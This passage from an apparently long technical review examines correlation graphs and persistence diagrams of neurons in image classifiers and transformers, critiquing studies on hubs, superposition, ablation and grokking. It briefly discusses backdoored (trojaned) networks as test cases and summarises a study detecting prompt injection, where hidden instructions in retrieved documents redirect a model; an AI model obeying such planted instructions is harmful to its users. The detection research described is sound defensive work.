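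The lists carry information about how a network was trained and which class of images it received, but so do ordinary Vietoris–Rips diagrams of loops. In distinguishing the four training methods, one way of comparing these diagrams scored 0.85 on MNIST and another scored 0.98 on CIFAR-10, both better than the new method. On the image classes, the new method was best in four of 12 settings. A baseline that compared the correlation matrices entry by entry mostly scored near chance, as expected when neurons are numbered arbitrarily.

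This is good evidence for a descriptive claim, but Songdechakraiwut and Wu also conclude that a network processes each class through "distinct functional mechanisms". The result could occur without distinct mechanisms. Two neurons that output a + b and a − b have a correlation of 1 over inputs on which only a varies, and 0 over inputs on which a and b vary independently by the same amount. Each neuron computes the same function in both cases. If handwritten 1s vary mainly in slant and 8s vary in several ways, the correlations between neurons will differ for the two digits even though every digit passes through the same mechanism. Songdechakraiwut and Wu do not identify or alter any neuron.

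### Communities of neurons

Horta and colleagues get closer to individual neurons using ordinary graph analysis, without persistent homology. The edges in their co-activation graph are Spearman correlations above 0.3, computed from the ranks of activations rather than their values. For a MobileNetV2 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the graph has 4,012 vertices and 184,144 edges, about 2% of the possible edges.

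The graph also includes the output neurons, each labeled with the class it represents. Horta and colleagues ran the Louvain algorithm, which finds communities, or groups of vertices with more edge weight among them than expected from each vertex's total edge weight. On CIFAR-10 it put deer, dog and horse in one community, frog, bird and cat in another, and the four vehicles in a third. Ten runs gave the same result. At a coarser setting the two animal communities merged. On Fashion-MNIST it grouped T-shirts with pullovers, coats and shirts; trousers with dresses; and sandals with sneakers, ankle boots and bags.

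These groups make sense, apart perhaps from the bags, but they are groups of classes. A network that often confuses dogs with horses will have correlated outputs for the two, so the output neurons might form the same groups even without the hidden neurons. Horta and colleagues suggest that the animal communities contain neurons for animal parts, but leave the question to future work.

Horta and colleagues tested whether central neurons matter by removing neurons one at a time, in order of a centrality score, and measuring accuracy after each removal. With PageRank, which scores a neuron highly if its neighbours also score highly, accuracy fell steeply in all three networks when the top neurons were removed first, while removing the bottom ones first had little effect at first. Degree, the sum of a neuron's edge weights, was unreliable. High-degree neurons mattered more on CIFAR-10, low-degree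 neurons mattered more on Fashion-MNIST, and there was little difference on handwritten digits. Horta and colleagues warn that the results depend on the cut-off of 0.3, which they chose by trial. The results may also depend on which layers the neurons are in. If the top-ranked neurons are concentrated in one layer, removing them mostly shows that the network depends on that layer.

### Whether neurons are the right vertices

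If a neuron responds to several unrelated things, its edges in a correlation graph mix them too. The AI company Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding" because many neurons do this. A well-known example is a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts.

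Superposition could create a loop among neurons even when the underlying concepts are unrelated. Suppose four unrelated concepts p, q, r and s each have variance 1, and four neurons output p + q, q + r, r + s and s + p. Neighbouring neurons share one concept, so they have a correlation of 0.5, while opposite neurons share none. The loop appears in the diagram as the point (0.5, 1). If the concepts themselves are the vertices, every distance is 1 and there is no loop, so it would be wrong to interpret the neurons' loop as a ring of related features.

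The case against using neurons as units of interpretation weakened in 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata (October 2026) argues that researchers, himself included, misread the early examples of neurons that seemed to mix unrelated jobs. He looks at each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them poles. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In his view, most of the apparent mixing comes from neurons extending their original job to related ones. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single job.

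In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a related model, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They acknowledge that some neurons do mix concepts. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as the learned features that many researchers had adopted instead.

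A network may not be readable even if its individual neurons are. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons for each token (a word or piece of a word), though a smaller share of their total. Among the Gemma 3 models, the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, published by Anthropic) examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A correlation graph pools thousands of inputs, so it can link a neuron to unrelated concepts that appear in separate inputs. For example, one neuron in the paper adds the name John both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the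 fourth Gospel. It has a single, clear output, but in a correlation graph it could have edges to both hacking neurons and scripture neurons.

Interpretation is also harder when a neuron's positive and negative activations, which Cammarata calls poles, serve different functions. A single vertex then combines both, and taking the absolute correlation hides which pole produced an edge. Giving each pole its own vertex would solve this. ReLU neurons don't have this problem because they have no negative pole.

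On this evidence, neurons are a more reasonable choice of vertices than they seemed in 2023. However, most of the new evidence comes from language models, while most of the persistence diagrams were computed from small image classifiers.

### Graphs of learned features

The alternative is to use learned features as vertices. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature and ideally stands for one concept.

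*Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability* describes an attempt to do this for the language model GPT-2-small, on the grounds that raw weights and activations reveal little in language models. The method is a variant of Mapper, which divides the data into overlapping groups, makes each group a vertex, and joins groups that overlap. It produces a graph to look at, not a persistence diagram. In one part of the graph, three neighbouring groups respond first to phrases like "attributed to" and "associated with", then to words like "connect" and "belong", and then to phrases like "in conjunction with" and "according to". The post presents these as increasingly explicit ways of relating things. The sequence is plausible, but a person chose this part of a large graph, read the words, and then named it, and nobody tested whether the model uses the arrangement.

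Sparse autoencoder features are rarely active, so most correlation distances between them would be close to 1, where a persistence diagram shows little beyond sampling error. The diagram would also depend on the dictionary, so training a different autoencoder on the same network could change it.

### Altering the neurons

To show that particular neurons do a particular job, researchers have to alter them and observe the change they predicted. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares this to lesion studies, in which neuroscientists infer what a brain region does from the effects of damage to it. In a network, researchers can set activations to zero or to their average, add noise to them, or replace them with the activations produced by another input.

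He and colleagues tested neurons chosen from correlation graphs. For each question, they built a graph of one layer from the correlations between neuron activations across the image and text tokens, then set the 1% of neurons with the highest degree to zero. This reduced accuracy more than zeroing the most active neurons or random ones, in both models and on both sets of questions. They also replaced the activation of one neuron in a strongly connected pair with that of the other, which did little harm. Using the negative of the other neuron's activation did the most damage, more than using random values. The sign of a correlation therefore affects the model's performance, although correlation distance discards it.

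This is evidence that highly connected neurons are important, but degree is a simple sum and involves no persistence diagram. The experiment also shows little about what the neurons do, since the damage affected questions about colour and questions about counting alike. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that masking as few as three neurons can ruin a language model with billions of parameters, and that the damage extends to every kind of task. A general loss of accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has any specific role. The same limitation applies to *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025), in which masking the neurons in ten "functional networks", less than 2% of GPT-2's neurons, did more harm than masking 15% at random.

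Horta and colleagues propose a more specific test, in which removing the central neurons of the footwear community should hurt the recognition of sandals more than that of coats, but they did not run it. For the related purpose of steering models, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons directly by what activates them and what they add to the output. This worked about as well as trained methods do.

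No published experiment seems to have altered neurons chosen from a persistence diagram and checked a prediction about their role. Trojaned networks would be good test cases. If a long-lived loop carries the trigger's signal, switching off its neurons should disable the backdoor and leave ordinary images correctly classified, while switching off equally active neurons from the same layers should leave the backdoor working. Neurons that can substitute for one another would have to be switched off together. In the five-neuron example, deleting A doesn't move the point (0.293, 1) because the loop through E remains, so finding no effect from deleting A alone would not show that the loop is unimportant.

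## Transformers and language models

Most of the persistence diagrams described so far come from small image classifiers. Current language models are transformers, and their design changes what a correlation between neurons means.

A transformer splits a text into tokens and gives each token a list of numbers, its hidden state. Each layer updates the hidden states in two steps. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a small feedforward network then processes each token separately. Each step adds its result to the hidden state instead of replacing it. Every layer therefore reads from and writes to the same hidden state, which is called the residual stream.

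### Correlation over tokens or over texts

A text of 500 tokens gives each neuron 500 activations, so a researcher has to choose what goes into the activation vector. There are three main options:

- the neuron's activations on the tokens of a single text, which gives one correlation graph per text
- one activation from each of many texts, such as the activation on the last token, which gives one graph per dataset
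- the activations on all the tokens of many texts pooled together, which also gives one graph per dataset

Computing correlations over pooled tokens instead of within each text can reverse the result. Suppose two neurons output (0, 2, 0, 2) and (2, 4, 2, 4) on the four tokens of one text, and they swap outputs on a second text. Within each text their correlation is 1 and their distance is 0, but over the eight pooled tokens their correlation is 0 and their distance is 1.

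Neighbouring tokens are also not independent samples. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) measures how similar a layer's activations are at positions a given number of tokens apart and finds that the similarity grows with depth. The proposed explanation is that deeper layers represent more abstract properties of the text, which stay the same over longer stretches.

When a neuron's activations at nearby tokens are correlated, correlations between neurons measured within one text are less certain than they would be with the same number of independent tokens. Suppose two unrelated neurons each have activations with a correlation of 0.9 between adjacent tokens, 0.81 between tokens two apart, and so on. Over 1,024 tokens, the measured correlation between the two neurons is about as uncertain as one from 107 independent tokens, with a standard error of about 0.10 instead of 0.03.

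### What counts as a neuron

*Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, by Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025), is the main study of correlation graphs in language models. They use the coordinates of the hidden state as vertices and call them neurons. The smallest GPT-2 model has 768 of these coordinates, but each of its feedforward networks has 3,072 neurons in the usual sense, meaning units with their own activation function. The vision–language experiments by He and colleagues, described in the previous section, also use coordinates.

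The coordinates of the hidden state are partly arbitrary. In a model such as Qwen2.5, an engineer can rotate the hidden state and adjust the weights that read and write it without changing the model's output. If two coordinates carry uncorrelated quantities a and b with variances 4 and 1, a rotation by 45° replaces them with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, which have a correlation of 0.6. The correlation distance between the two coordinates therefore falls from 1 to 0.4. This problem doesn't arise for neurons inside the feedforward networks, because the activation function acts on each one separately.

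The residual stream also makes activations in adjacent layers correlated. If a layer adds an uncorrelated update with a tenth of the stream's variance, each coordinate has a correlation of about 0.95 with its own value one layer earlier. In a correlation graph of a whole 32-layer model, these near-copies could account for 31 of every 32 deaths in dimension 0. Both groups avoid this by building a separate graph for each layer.

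Activation graphs are harder to adapt to transformers. Each edge weight in the graph depends on a fixed network weight, but attention recomputes the strength of the link between two tokens for every text. A graph that represented attention would also need a vertex for every coordinate at every token. With 4,096 coordinates and 1,024 tokens, that is about 4.2 million vertices per layer.

### Layers with thousands of neurons

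A layer of 4,096 neurons has 4,096 × 4,095 / 2 = 8,386,560 pairs, which is manageable for a spanning tree. It also has about 11.4 billion possible triangles, which makes a full Vietoris–Rips computation of loops impractical for most purposes. Researchers who want a graph for each text also have to repeat the computation thousands of times.

With so many pairs, chance correlations are also a serious problem. Among 8.4 million unrelated pairs, the largest correlation over 1,024 independent tokens would be near 0.17. If the tokens were as dependent as in the example above, it would be nearly 0.5.

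Leaving out the triangles, as Songdechakraiwut and Wu did on small networks, saves time. *Functional Connectivity Graph Neural Networks* (2025) gives the running time of this method, persistent graph homology, as n log n, where n is the number of edges.

Another way to shrink the graph is to keep only the strongest edges. Keeping 1% of them in a layer of 4,096 neurons leaves about 84,000, so each neuron has about 41 on average. If the selection uses absolute correlation, this is equivalent to stopping the filtration early. Births and deaths before the cut-off remain exact, and later ones are lost. Sampling neurons, as researchers did with the image classifiers, can shift births and deaths throughout the diagram.

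### Predicting how well a model predicts a text

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues asked whether a text's correlation graph can be used to estimate how well the model predicts that text. This is usually measured by perplexity, which is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that come next. They used one layer of the model to build a graph for each of about 10,000 texts of 256 to 1,024 tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They then trained simple predictors, called probes, on 80% of the texts and tested them on the rest.

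The table shows R² on the test texts. The probes are either linear or small neural networks with one hidden layer.

| Model | Activations, linear | Activations, network | Graph, linear | Graph, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

Removing 90% of the graph's edges made little difference to the results, and with only 1% left, R² was still above 0.6. Sparse graphs also worked for six larger models, up to Qwen2.5-14B with 5,120 coordinates per layer, where the best R² was above 0.91. The graphs also outperformed activations at predicting when an artwork appeared and where a place is, but by a smaller margin. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the best scores for artworks were 0.55 with graphs and 0.46 with activations, and for places they were 0.71 and 0.64.

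The linear and one-hidden-layer probes take as input the whole correlation matrix, which for GPT-2 has 589,824 entries in a fixed order. None of this work uses a persistence diagram, which would discard the order and, in dimension 0, keep only 767 numbers. The results show that correlations contain information about a text, but they do not show that a diagram would preserve it.

It is also unclear what the probes detect. Chance correlations between unrelated neurons are about twice as large over 256 tokens as over 1,024, so the length of a text can be inferred from its graph. Longer texts provide more context, which tends to lower perplexity. Repetition could also matter, because a repetitive text is easy to predict and produces a small range of hidden states. The published comparison is with activations only. Adding length and a measure of repetition as baselines would show how much of the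 0.91 depends on anything beyond these two properties.

Much of the graph seems to depend on the model rather than the text. When Zheng, Yuan and colleagues averaged the graphs of Qwen2.5-0.5B over exam questions in each of ten subjects, every pair of averages had a correlation above 0.9. The averages for mathematics, physics and engineering had correlations above 0.98 with one another and below 0.95 with the average for law.

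He and colleagues trained similar probes on three vision–language models and six sets of questions. A graph neural network, which passes information along the edges, was more accurate than a linear probe in 15 of the 18 combinations of model and question set. Both probes used the same graphs, so this result doesn't show whether graphs work better than activations. For detecting hallucinated answers, they also compared the graph probe with a text-only baseline, a probe on the average word embedding of the question and answer. The graph probe was right 79% to 91% of the time, and the baseline about 65%. Because the baseline uses only the text, the graph probe's advantage could come from any information inside the model, whether or not it is in the correlations.

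### Hubs and redundancy

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues also looked for hubs, the coordinates with the highest total correlation to the others. They averaged the graphs of two Qwen2.5 models over the whole dataset and picked the top 50 hubs. Nearly 40 of these were hubs in every text.

They then set 1% of the coordinates in a middle layer to zero and gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Zeroing random coordinates lowered accuracy by less than 1%, and zeroing the most active ones lowered it by at least 20%. Removing the hubs lowered it by 45.4% in the smallest of five models, rising to 69.8% in the largest. The rise probably reflects the larger models' higher original scores rather than a greater dependence on hubs. The published MMLU scores of these models run from about 47% to 80%, so if the drops are relative to each model's original score, every model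 ends up near 25%, the score for guessing.

Transformers often produce a few very large activations, especially on the first token, which may explain both findings because the correlation formula includes that token. If two otherwise unrelated coordinates with variance 1 both output 100 on one token out of 512, their correlation is about 0.95. The same coordinates would then look like hubs across many texts, and removing them is known to severely damage a model's performance. However, removing coordinates chosen by activation did less damage than removing those chosen by correlation, which is evidence against this explanation. Rebuilding the graphs without the first token would be an easy way to test it.

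In a middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the weakly correlated coordinates were the dispensable ones. Removing the 10% with the lowest degree lowered the model's accuracy by only 2.86%, and removing 25% lowered it by 11.73%. Work on image classifiers had proposed that strongly correlated neurons duplicate one another, which would lead one to expect a network to tolerate losing those neurons instead.

This shows that a high correlation is a poor guide to what a model can do without, but it doesn't rule out duplication. A model can sometimes lose any one of a group of duplicates but not all of them, and zeroing the hubs removes many at once. The experiment by He and colleagues, in which one coordinate took over its partner's activation with little harm, is consistent with this explanation.

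### Attention heads as vertices

A transformer layer contains several attention heads, each of which selects the tokens it draws information from. In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) use heads as vertices, which keeps the graph small. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, which gives 1,024 vertices. The researchers measure a head's activity on a token as the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream, and correlate these activities over about 49,000 pooled tokens of varied text.

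Heads in the same layer read the same stream, so they can rise and fall together without having anything else in common. Li and colleagues correct for this with a partial correlation, which removes the part that a third quantity r explains:

(corr(i, j) − corr(i, r) · corr(j, r)) / √((1 − corr(i, r)²)(1 − corr(j, r)²)).

If two heads each have a correlation of 0.8 with the size of the stream and 0.64 with each other, their partial correlation controlling for that size is 0, and the distance between them rises from 0.36 to 1. As printed, the correction uses the size of the stream before the first layer, so it may miss what the earlier layers add.

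In Llama-3.1, groups of four heads share some of their weights, which gives the method a known structure to recover. In the corrected graph, the average absolute correlation was 0.360 within these groups and 0.176 between heads of different groups in the same layer. A community-detection algorithm placed 79.5% of heads with the majority of their group, compared with 68.5% when the researchers shuffled heads within layers. The method, which uses no persistence diagrams, thus detects a real feature of the architecture, though one that the model's specification already describes.

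*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) applies persistent homology to attention heads. Each point is one head's attention pattern over a model's response, written as a list of T² numbers for T tokens, and the distance between points is Euclidean. This distance can be as large as √(2T), so diagrams of long and short responses are not directly comparable. It measures whether two heads attend to the same tokens, not whether their activity rises and falls together.

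### A persistence diagram with neurons as points

The work closest to the diagrams in the earlier sections is *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, by Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025). They studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model retrieves. For Mistral 7B, they recorded the hidden state of the last token in each of 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned inputs.

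For each input and each pair of consecutive layers, they plotted each of the 4,096 coordinates as a point in the plane, with its value in the earlier layer on the horizontal axis and its value in the later layer on the vertical axis. They computed a Vietoris–Rips diagram of these points and added up the lifetimes of its loops. Two coordinates are close if they have similar values on this one input, so the distance doesn't involve correlation across inputs. The clean and poisoned groups differed significantly, most clearly from about layer 12, where total lifetime rose for the poisoned inputs relative to the clean ones.

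When Fay and colleagues randomly permuted the coordinates, the difference between clean and poisoned inputs disappeared. They conclude that the signal relies on specific pathways between neurons, but a difference in correlation could be a simpler explanation. Since each layer adds to the hidden state, the points lie in a band around the diagonal. If both sets of values have variance 1 and their correlation is r, the standard deviation of the cloud is √(1 + r) along the diagonal and √(1 − r) across it, or 1.40 and 0.22 for r = 0.95. If clean and poisoned inputs differ in r, their clouds have different shapes and will tend to have different loops. Permuting the coordinates brings r close to 0 for both groups, which would also remove the difference. Comparing the diagrams with r would separate the two explanations.

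Fay and colleagues also suggest finding the informative layers without labels by looking for those where total lifetime varies most across all inputs. The rank correlation between this variance and the gap between clean and poisoned inputs was 0.78. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because when two groups of equal size have means that differ by D, the difference adds D²/4 to their combined variance. The same difference would add much less in a stream of real inputs with few attacks.

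### Tokens and prompts as points

Most recent work on the topology of language models treats inputs as points, which reveals little about correlations between neurons. As in the rotation example, rotating the hidden state preserves every Euclidean distance between inputs, and therefore their persistence diagram, but can change the correlations between coordinates from 0 to 0.6.

Most of the study by Fay and colleagues is of this kind. They computed persistence diagrams from sets of 4,096 inputs in six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. Poisoned inputs were farther apart than clean ones and mostly formed fewer loops, and a classifier using summaries of the diagrams separated clean sets from poisoned sets perfectly. But a linear classifier on the raw activations of Mistral 7B was at least 99.5% accurate on single inputs, a much harder task. The 64 clean sets and 64 poisoned sets were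 also drawn from about 62,000 inputs, so the sets used for training must have shared many inputs with those used for testing.

Other studies differ mainly in what the points are:

- *TIPS* (2026) uses the tokens of a single question, layer by layer.
- *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) follows the last-token states of 250 prompts per condition through training.
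- *TopoSteer* (2026) computes diagrams of activation vectors to choose the layers at which to steer a model.
- *HOLE*, from December 2025, tracks clusters of inputs in classifiers.

Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on generalization in *Topological Signatures of Grokking*. In grokking, a network memorizes its training examples early and generalizes only much later. The team trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo a prime p, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The points are the p vectors the network uses to represent the numbers. For p = 197, the longest loop lifetime stayed near 0.08 while the network memorized, then rose to between 0.20 and 0.25 as it began to generalize.

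Tang and colleagues also shuffled some of the training labels. With up to 10% shuffled, the networks still generalized and the loop still appeared. With 20% or more, they didn't generalize within the 60,000 training steps, and the loop didn't appear. This is stronger evidence than a correlation across unrelated networks because the architecture stays the same, although the loop is made up of numbers rather than neurons.

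In this case the neurons might form a matching loop. If the numbers lie on a single circle, each coordinate traces a cosine wave as the number runs from 0 to p − 1, and the correlation between two coordinates is the cosine of their phase difference. If the phases were spread evenly, the coordinates would form the same kind of ring as the earlier mixtures of a and b, with a death near 0.5. Tang and colleagues did not build a correlation graph. They found that their networks use several frequencies, which could blur the ring.

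### Redundancy and generalization remain untested

None of these studies tests whether transformers with less correlated neurons generalize better. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues compare texts within one trained model, so their results concern which texts are easy rather than which models generalize. Li and colleagues also study models that were already trained, as do He and colleagues. *Data-Efficient Neural Training with Dynamic Connectomes* uses persistence diagrams, computed from the correlation distances between neurons, to decide when to stop training, but only for small fully connected networks and VGG-style image classifiers.

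Large language models are poorly suited to studying the generalization gap because they typically see most of their training text only once or a few times, so the gap is small and leaves little to predict. Correlations between coordinates are also noisy when computed within a single text. Even over 1,024 tokens, at most 1,023 coordinates can be mutually uncorrelated, so the 5,120 coordinates of Qwen2.5-14B will show some redundancy regardless of what the model has learned.

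The grokking transformers avoid both problems. Their generalization gap starts large and then nearly vanishes, with no change in depth or width. For p = 113 there are only 12,769 possible inputs, so the correlations could be computed over all of them, with no sampling error. The two feedforward networks have 512 neurons in total, giving 130,816 pairs and about 22 million triangles, few enough to compute a full diagram in both dimensions. Tang and colleagues trained each network on a laptop in about ten minutes. If the redundancy explanation holds for transformers, the average death in dimension 0 should rise as the network begins to generalize, but not when the labels are shuffled.
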